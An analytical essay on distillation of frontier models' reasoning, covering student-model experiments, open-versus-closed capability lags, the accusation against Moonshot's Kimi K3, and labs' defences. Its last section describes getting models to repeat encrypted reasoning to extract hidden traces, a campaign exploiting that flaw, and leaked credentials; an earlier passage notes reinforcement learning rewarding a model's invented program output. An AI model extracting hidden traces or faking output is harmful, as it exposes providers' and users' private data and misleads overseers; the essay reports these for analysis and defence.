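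When the helper model learned from R1 itself, rebuilt traces worked better than the originals in several tests. Qwen, for example, scored 74.1% on MATH500 with traces rebuilt from R1's answers alone and 72.2% with R1's own traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backtracking and dead ends in real traces are noise for a student, while a helper that knows the answer writes a cleaner solution. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds instead that backtracking can help. In its theoretical model, the backtracking in traces from a model trained by reinforcement learning lets a student fine-tuned on them avoid exponential growth in the computation it needs to find an answer.

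The experiment can't distinguish between them. With 500 problems and scores near 73%, chance alone typically moves a result by about 2 points, as much as the whole difference. The rebuilt traces also contain some second thoughts. One published example, about dividing a platoon of soldiers into brigades, includes repeated doubts about its result and further checks of it.

Training on more replies helped in mathematics and science. As the number of questions grew from 5,000 to 15,000, Qwen's score rose from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Its programming score fell slightly, and even R1's real traces lowered Llama's LiveCodeBench score from 13.1% to 9.8%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the traces' mathematical style and the demands of code. For programming, bare answers can be better training text than traces, even for a student that needs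 traces in other subjects. Llama's score on HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, rose from 20.7% to 51.2% when the researchers gave it bare answers to the programming questions and kept traces for the rest.

### Why answers alone can lower a score

Llama's MATH500 score fell from 42.1% to 13.0% after training on correct answers from GPT-5.4 mini, but it was 44.0% after training on R1's answers. The two teachers are almost equally accurate on that test, so the difference must lie mainly in how they write.

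A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so the steps it writes serve as scratch paper. If $t$ is the working that a student writes before its answer $a$ to a question $x$, its chance of giving that answer is

$$p_S(a\mid x)=\sum_t p_S(t\mid x)\,p_S(a\mid x,t)$$

Fine-tuning on answers alone makes the student more likely to write no reasoning, or only as much as the teacher's polished answer contains. The student is unlikely to get a hard problem right without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini can answer briefly because it has already worked through the problem in a hidden trace, but the student learns to write the same kind of answer without that step.

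Summaries can do even more harm, because they describe work without showing it. A student that trains on sentences such as "first I'll compute both vectors" learns to announce a calculation without doing it. After training on summaries and answers, Qwen solved 1.6% of JEEBench. Training on R1's answers and summaries of its traces did much less damage, leaving Qwen at 24.0%, so the style of the text again mattered.

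Two other causes probably contributed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already tuned Qwen for problems like those in MATH500, in which case almost any further training could disturb what it had learned. LiveCodeBench also expects code in a particular format, so Qwen's fall from 28.9% to 0.8% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers looks more like a failure to follow that format than a loss of programming ability. So low scores after training on answers don't prove that the answers contained nothing useful, especially since Qwen did learn from the rebuilt traces, which drew on the same answers.

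### What remains after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their students straight after fine-tuning, but a real follower would go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues criticise earlier research for stopping too soon. They trained small models on the same questions with distillation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, except for the smallest student, which had a smaller teacher. The scores are averages over GSM8K, Minerva and MATH500.

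| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The last two columns are the relevant comparison for a lab that plans to do reinforcement learning anyway. The teacher's traces added between 0.5 and 1.3 points for the Qwen students and 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma. The Qwen models start far ahead for their size, which may be why they had less to gain. Fine-tuning on the traces alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 27 points, but reinforcement learning without a teacher raised it by 30. This fits Lambert's view that distillation matters less as labs do more reinforcement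 learning.

The two methods also change a student in different ways. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text amounts to minimising

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity becomes very large when the teacher writes something to which the student assigns almost no probability, so the student has to give some probability to all the teacher's approaches, even those it can't yet carry out reliably. Reinforcement learning with a term that encourages variety comes close to minimising the reverse, $D(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, where $p_T$ is now an ideal teacher that strongly favours correct answers. Under this objective, a student loses little by ignoring a correct approach if it has another that works. Distillation therefore increases the range of solutions a student can produce, and reinforcement learning afterwards makes it produce them more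 reliably. Javaheri and colleagues found the pattern that this predicts. Reinforcement learning gave better results on a single attempt, while distillation gave better results when a student had up to 128 attempts at each problem.

Distillation can correct a fault that reinforcement learning would make worse. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a habit of writing Python programs and inventing their output. The invented output was often correct, so reinforcement learning rewarded and strengthened the habit. The teacher's traces contained no such programs, and distillation removed the habit. The student scored 84.7% with distillation and 79.3% with reinforcement learning.

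### Exact traces against approximate ones

Javaheri and colleagues then asked whether a student needs the teacher's exact traces. They used the same Qwen teacher, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student, and had a weak model expand summaries of the teacher's traces into approximate ones. After fine-tuning, the student trained on approximate traces was behind the one trained on exact traces, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap on Minerva and MATH500. Both students stayed ahead of one that had received only reinforcement learning, so the gap didn't close simply because enough reinforcement learning makes every student equal. When the weak model wrote traces without seeing the summaries, they brought no gain on the harder problems, so the useful information must have come from the teacher.

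The researchers repeated the comparison with two closed teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They had obtained these models' hidden traces through a flaw, which they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, the approximate traces again worked about as well as the exact ones. The researchers had no exact traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison.

The questions were easy for these teachers. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, against an average of about 6,100 for R1 on harder material. A summary can keep most of the substance of 175 tokens, so an exact trace can add little and the weak model has only small gaps to fill. Exact traces may be more useful on harder questions. When the researchers gave the students of the open Qwen teacher a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder questions, exact traces gained a small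 advantage.

OpenAI seems to have found the opposite. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, explains why the company considers it important for cyber safety to protect exact traces. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, some with exact traces and others with high-level summaries. The students with exact traces did better after supervised fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O'Shei doesn't name the models or give their scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear from that account. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, since it hides its own traces.

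| Experiment | Tasks | Reasoning compared | Later reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, science, programming | Rebuilt traces and summaries | None | Rebuilt traces much better |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Mathematics | Exact traces and rebuilt traces | Yes | About equal |
| OpenAI | Coding and defensive security | Exact traces and summaries | Light | Exact traces better |

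These results are compatible. OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries, and the experiments on GPT-5.4 mini had already shown how badly a student can do on raw summaries. A competent follower would first rebuild the reasoning from the summaries, an option that OpenAI's comparison, as O'Shei describes it, leaves out. The amount of reinforcement learning may also have mattered. In the Oxford-led experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, exact traces had an advantage until reinforcement learning removed it, and less reinforcement learning might remove only part of it.

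The type of task may matter most. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, and a student model can work backwards from it to a possible method. In a long coding or security task, the model makes many decisions in response to what its tools return, and a summary may leave out why it dropped one line of investigation for another. Javaheri and colleagues argue that rebuilding the reasoning should also work on these tasks, because an agent produces many intermediate outputs that a follower can see, but they didn't test this. Exact traces may well have a lasting advantage over rebuilt ones on long tasks. OpenAI's result makes that more likely but doesn't prove it.

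### From small students to leading models

All the detailed results on rebuilt traces come from students with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while Z.AI's GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion. The small students remained far below their teachers. With R1's real traces, Qwen reached 43.7% on JEEBench, closing only about a quarter of the gap between its original score and R1's. But the students trained on just 10,000 examples, and a lab would use about a million, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small student could learn at most.

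A larger student could gain either more or less from a rival's reasoning than a smaller one. It can learn methods that are beyond a small model, as the contrast between the two Qwen models on s1's questions suggests. It is also closer in ability to its teacher, so it may avoid the trouble that weak students have learning from very strong teachers. But a larger model finds more correct solutions by itself, so it has less need of a teacher to get reinforcement learning started.

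A comparison at 32 billion parameters gives some support to the second possibility. Javaheri and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5-32B model trained by a modern form of reinforcement learning averaged 93.6% on the three mathematics tests, while DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model averaged 91.4%. In early 2025, DeepSeek had found distillation far better than reinforcement learning for this base model. Reinforcement learning has improved since then, but the tests are also different. Both models score above 90% on the newer comparison, which leaves little room for one to beat the other, and they learned from different questions.

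The students' starting point, more than their size, makes it hard to draw conclusions about Moonshot or Z.AI. Llama and the Qwen base models had little or no training in extended reasoning, and much of what they gained was the habit of reasoning at length. A Chinese lab's current model already has that habit. The lab wants better judgement in a particular field, such as when to abandon a failing approach in a large piece of software. We therefore can't assume that such a model would gain the 10 or 20 points seen in these experiments. Two more general findings do carry over. The same text can help or harm depending on how well it suits the student, and some of the benefit measured after fine-tuning disappears once the student has had reinforcement learning.

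A more decisive experiment would start with a model that already reasons well and train several copies of it on the same questions in coding, security and mathematics. The copies would differ only in what they received before reinforcement learning: nothing, answers, exact traces from a leading model, traces rebuilt from that model's summaries, or traces from the best open-weight model. All would then undergo the same long reinforcement learning. Comparing the copies given exact traces with those given open-weight traces would show how much a follower gains from using the leading model rather than an open one. Comparing them with the copies given rebuilt traces would show how much a lab protects by hiding its reasoning. The researchers should also record how much extra computing power the other copies need to match the best one, because that is easier to convert into months than a test score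 is.

A leading lab could run this experiment with its own model as the teacher, since it has the exact traces and needs nobody's permission. University researchers could study rebuilt traces by using an open-weight reasoning model and treating its visible traces as hidden. Full-size runs would cost the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS estimated. Repeating the experiment with students of 8, 30 and 100 billion parameters would cost far less and would show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as the student gets larger.

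## How much of the catch-up comes from rivals' outputs

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on a leading lab's model. The alternative is to measure how far behind the followers are and then ask what besides rivals' outputs could have brought them so close. Even the gap is hard to measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from spring 2026, was either about two months or about eight months behind the American leaders, depending on the tests.

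### Measuring the gap

Most comparisons use open-weight models to stand for the followers, because the best of them come from Chinese labs. If such a model comes out on day $t_o$ with a score of $s_o$, its lag is

$$t_o-\min\{t_c : s_c\ge s_o\}$$

where $t_c$ and $s_c$ are the release dates and scores of closed models. In other words, one finds the first closed model that did at least as well and counts the days in between.

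The results differ mainly because the analyses use different scores. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps old and new models on one scale. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the firm's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Epoch AI has its own Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a person would need.

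Two government bodies also run their own tests of models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, combines nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Digital Watch reports the result in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 tests of narrow cyber skills (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

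| Measure | Recent lag | Earlier lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1), 71 days (Llama 3.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average since January 2026 | 3 months in an older edition |
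| METR task lengths | 4.4 months (September 2026) | not given |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | 6–10 months for most of 2025 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | 8 months (DeepSeek V4, April 2026) | not given |

The Progress Index figures give each model's lag on the day its weights came out. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight model appears, so K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release had become 93 days when Raschka calculated it for 3 December.

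A difference of a month or two between measures means little. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 153 days earlier. But the confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, K2.6 would be more than eight months behind, because GPT-5 had passed that level in August 2025, while at the high end it would be ahead of every closed model then on sale. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the comparison is more reliable than the interval suggests.

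The measures also show different trends. The lag on the Intelligence Index has shrunk a great deal since 2024, while the lag on Epoch's index has hardly moved. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}=1.74$ times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They could hardly sustain their rate if much of their progress came from copying closed models, because they would have less to learn from those models as the gap narrowed.

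### Why benchmarks flatter followers

*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on the nine benchmarks with public data, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private data. A lab can prepare for a public test without training on its exact questions, for example by collecting similar problems or by focusing its reinforcement learning on the skills that well-known tests measure.

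This probably accounts for part of the disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only 2.2 months older. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. According to CAISI's text, copied in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, two of the nine benchmarks were held out, so no lab could have trained on them. These were a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built itself. UK AISI's cyber tests placed the model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, or five to eight months behind. The choice of subjects tested must matter too, since CAISI's other seven benchmarks were not held out.

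Old tests also hide differences between the best models. Kimi K3 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 both score close to the maximum on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, so it can't show which is better. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead uses different tests for each period and sets the best score in each period to 100. By that method, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. GPT-4o was then seven months old, so the measured lag is almost three months shorter than on the Intelligence Index.

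A benchmark score also doesn't show how the lab obtained it. Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmarks at the highest effort setting, where the model writes the most reasoning. 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* reports that, in Nathan Lambert's experience, closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

Distillation can similarly make a model look better than it is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on a particular set of benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and cites OpenAI's own "mini" models, which are often weaker at recalling facts. A larger gap on private tests could therefore result from copying or from ordinary test preparation.

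### What else could have closed the gap

Even eight months is a short lag for labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI considers three ways they could make up for the shortage: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs.

A shortage of chips gives a lab good reason to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. But a lab needs chips to find out whether an idea works on a large scale, and AI companies spend most of their computing power on such experiments. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. Epoch AI therefore doubts that followers invent faster than leaders.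 Dylan Patel's judgement that Moonshot is as skilled as the American labs doesn't contradict this, because an equally skilled lab with fewer chips would still be behind.

Replicating a method is easier than inventing it, partly because the follower already knows it works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Followers can learn from papers, gossip, new hires and the product itself. But leaders read followers' papers too, and followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. They could skip many of those experiments if they could learn everything they needed from other labs'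 discoveries.

Epoch AI also points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. That is close to the whole lag on several of the public indices. A lab with enough chips could therefore keep the gap to its observed size by replicating new methods quickly, without copying any outputs.

The number of chips the followers have is uncertain because they buy some legally, rent some abroad and allegedly smuggle others. Epoch AI's best guess is that the gap in computing power between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. It adds that American investment in data centres could widen both gaps.

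A strong model trained with little computing power is poor evidence of distillation, because labs evidently differ so much in how well they use that power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations to train and scores 148.2 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, nearly six months older, scores 150.0 and took a speculative $6.6\times10^{25}$, so Moonshot came within two points with about an eleventh of the computation. But xAI's Grok 4 scores only 147.4, although Epoch AI's speculative estimate for it is $5\times10^{26}$, 86 times as much as for K2.5, and by Musk's own account xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology too.

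Training on a leader's outputs favours the follower more clearly than the other two methods do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, and matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times more pretraining for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times more for the MATH benchmark. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from such cases that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but does not remove it.

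A rough calculation turns this into months. Suppose that distillation multiplies the value of a follower's computing power by $k$, and that the leaders' computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of $G$ each year. Losing access to all teachers would then set the follower back by

$$12\times\frac{\ln k}{\ln G}\ \text{months}$$

With $k=3$, this gives six months if $G=10$ and four months if $G=30$. With $k=5$, it gives eight months if $G=10$ and six months if $G=30$. Both values of $G$ are assumptions, and $k$ is an interpretation of "several". On these numbers, a follower four months behind would be only eight to twelve months behind without distillation, so copying could account for as much time as the remaining gap.

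The loss should be smaller for unauthorised distillation, because a lab cut off from Claude can still learn from open-weight teachers. Epoch AI's evidence also comes mostly from fine-tuning with little reinforcement learning afterwards, and in small student models, more reinforcement learning removed much of the benefit. So Lambert's estimate of "a few months on a specific domain" is more plausible than the upper end of this range.

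### The accusation against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the company had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He described an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, which switched between methods of access to avoid detection. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

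Anthropic and OpenAI reacted differently. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and called adversarial distillation industrial espionage, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

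Randy Xian of Moonshot replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have had only 15 days to train a leading model. Lambert also doubted that there had been enough time. But Fable had already been deployed before it returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the earlier history.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses Mythos, the first model in Fable's class, and declines to release it |
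| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 (15 July in Xian's account) |

Fable was available on its first day through Anthropic's API and through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). If Moonshot could get past the restrictions on Chinese customers, it therefore had about three days of access in June and another 15 in July, spread over 37 days.

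That is enough time to collect useful text. At the rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, 640,000 exchanges a day, and at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, three days would yield 19 to 48 billion tokens. Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Training on it would be quick too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Kimi K3* gives K3 104 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. Fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens would then take

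$$6\times(104\times10^{9})\times(20\times10^{9})\approx1.2\times10^{22}$$

operations, or about half a day on 750 H100 chips.

K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, and a model of its size takes far longer than 37 days to build. Xian's joke therefore shows that Moonshot didn't pretrain K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but Kratsios hadn't alleged that. If Moonshot used Fable, it did so when K3 was nearly finished, with little time for reinforcement learning afterwards.

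The reply also doesn't cover earlier Claude models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling "U.S. models" in general. In February, Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company, including attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Moonshot would have had the text from that campaign months before K3's later training stages. K3 is therefore more likely to have been trained on outputs from Claude Opus than on outputs from Fable, although the public argument has been almost entirely about Fable.

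### What K3's design and scores suggest

Moonshot has published much of K3's design. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at its release, and divides many of them into 896 groups called experts. It uses only 16 experts for each token, which reduces computation. Two further changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, are meant to improve how information passes along a text and between the network's layers. Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training recipes, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. A rival's replies don't reveal how its network is built, so Moonshot must have got K3's design from its own work or from published research.

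The AI blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude is "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it, and attributes many of the gains to the model's size. On a preliminary, unofficial score, K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models in Epoch's index, which is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, because earlier models on the trend may have benefited from distillation too.

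People rated K3 differently depending on which tests they looked at. It came first for front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued the same, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

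Moonshot itself acknowledged that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and Sol. Raschka's lag of 95 days matches the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April and the planned release of K3's weights on 27 July. The later Epoch score of 158 that SCSP used also puts K3 level with GPT-5.5. thezvi put the gap at about six months, allowing for the difference between benchmarks and practical use. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and has no reason to flatter a rival, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, and did not think distillation could explain away its performance.

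K3 was much weaker at attacking software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest leading models. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. It failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models succeeded in 20, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

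The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this result supports the accusation. Fable refuses many cyber tasks, so a model trained on its outputs would have few examples to learn from. That explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, K3 should also do poorly in other subjects where Fable refuses. Fable refused most requests on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, yet K3 did better than expected and beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. The cyber result could also be because Moonshot left cyber material out of K3's training, or because K3 is worse at the long chains of reasoning that cyberattacks require.

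Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Both claims may be true, but the more advanced chips Moonshot had, the more of K3's ability could have come from Moonshot's own training rather than from Claude's outputs.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Users often point to a model's mannerisms as proof of copying. An early tester of K3 thought it had absorbed much of what makes recent Claude Opus models difficult but smart. On a test for the flattering phrase "You're absolutely right!", K3 scored almost as high as Claude, and thezvi wondered how much of that came from distillation. Other Chinese models have said they were Claude.

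A model with such habits has probably been trained on text by Claude, but that text may not have come from Anthropic's API. Replies by Claude and GPT are widespread on the web, and the open-weight models that other labs learn from may have picked up the same habits.

A lab that knowingly distils can also delete the teacher's name with a simple search, so a careful copier may show fewer signs than a lab that scraped the web carelessly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of heavy distillers produce a model that calls itself Claude, and that 20% of labs with only incidental exposure do too. Someone who thought heavy distillation as likely as not should then raise that probability from 50% to only

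$$\frac{0.5\times0.30}{0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.20}=60\%$$

Even proof of heavy distillation wouldn't show how much a model gained from it. A student model can copy a teacher's style without gaining its ability, as Llama did when it was trained on GPT-5.4 mini's polished answers and got worse at mathematics. A model could therefore sound just like Claude but have gained very little from it. It could also have learned a great deal from Claude's grades and corrections without sounding like Claude at all.

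### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would be the training data, but open weights don't provide it. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Moonshot could still show an independent auditor a dated list of what it used in K3's later training. To measure the gain, it could repeat those stages without the Claude text, starting from a copy of K3 saved before them. This would be much cheaper than the full comparison CNAS described, because Moonshot wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining.

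Anthropic could test part of the accusation without Moonshot's help. It has records of the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, and anyone with K3's weights can compute the probability that K3 assigns to a given text. Anthropic could compare replies that Moonshot received with similar replies that it never saw:

$$\Delta=\overline{\log p_{\text{K3}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{received}}-\overline{\log p_{\text{K3}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{not received}}$$

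The bars denote averages per token. A clearly positive $\Delta$ would suggest that K3 had trained on the received replies. A result near zero would be less informative, because Moonshot might have rewritten the text first or used Claude only as a grader. Anthropic or the White House could also publish the dates and number of the alleged exchanges with Fable, which would show whether they came early enough to matter.

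Researchers could estimate how much copying contributes to catch-up by comparing a lab's lag before and after it loses access to rivals' models. The evidence so far is ambiguous. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro, even though American labs had been tightening their defences. This would suggest that copying matters less if Moonshot had already lost access by then, but nobody has published when it lost access. Fable's suspension in June cut off every customer at once, but it lasted only 19 days, which is too short to show up in a gap measured in months.

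November's chip rule makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable for Chinese labs. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing skills within the same lab. Fewer chips should slow a lab's progress in most subjects. Losing Claude should slow it most in long coding tasks, where few open-weight teachers are as good, and least in mathematics, where many are. If Moonshot's lag grows by several months in coding but hardly changes in mathematics, copying was probably important. An American follower that lost access to its rivals' models but kept its chips would be a cleaner test.

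## Whether labs can keep their reasoning from rivals

The leading labs are already trying to cut rivals off, without waiting for such a test. In the summer of 2026, they learned that outsiders could read their encrypted reasoning, and by November OpenAI and Anthropic had made this much harder. A rival that gets access can still train on the answers and summaries every customer receives. Secrecy can therefore only reduce what a rival learns from each exchange and make each exchange more expensive.

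### What hiding the trace protects

An OpenAI experiment gives one estimate of what a lab gains by hiding its exact reasoning traces. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on coding and defensive security work, both with an "Astra-class" teacher. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the students' scores.

| Test of cyber skills | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
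|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After light reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After light reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The students could use up to about 520,000 tokens to get these scores. When OpenAI allowed only about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact traces. The exact traces probably taught that student to reason at length, which doesn't help if it has to stop early.

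许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic found a similar advantage in ordinary programming. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarised reasoning.

Exact traces added 8 to 10 points to the final scores on all three tests. Hiding them probably lowers a rival's scores by less than that, because a student model may learn enough from approximate traces rebuilt from the summaries.

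### Encryption and the July campaign

A model working on a long task needs to see its own earlier reasoning. The provider could store that reasoning on its servers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send it to the customer as encrypted text, and the customer's program returns it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that this saves storage and lets the provider detect any tampering. Although the customer can't read the encrypted text, the model has to be able to, so anyone who can get a model to repeat the reasoning can read it without the key.

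OpenAI first saw signs of a distillation campaign against its models on 1 July 2026. The activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, according to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI stopped the campaign. The operators had exploited a flaw that let them use encrypted reasoning outside the conversation it came from. They did not break the encryption or get into stored conversations, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September.

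OpenAI has not published how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded. If every one had produced a trace of 6,000 tokens, the two days would have yielded 96 million tokens, less than half a percent of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. But 16,000 traces would be 16 times as many as the s1 project used to improve its student model's math skills.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical evidence and told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details for security reasons. The campaign peaked eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so any reasoning collected then could have helped only a later model, such as K3.1 Pro.

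In August, Panfilov and colleagues, a team led from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, reported the same kind of weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, after disclosing it to the companies. On 120 programming problems, the text they recovered was usually about as long as the original reasoning, based on the providers' token counts. This suggests they recovered most of the reasoning, although they had no originals to compare it with.

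The same weakness put ordinary customers' private data at risk. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with a model, including encrypted blocks they can't read. From 315,320 such blocks, Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials, along with 367 items of personal information. Some people had removed private details from the readable part of a log without knowing that the encrypted part still contained them.

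OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the July campaign. In GPT-6.2, released in November, it also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation history that produced it and stopped older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic made similar changes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Customers who opened API accounts after 31 August can't edit the history of a conversation with these two models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.

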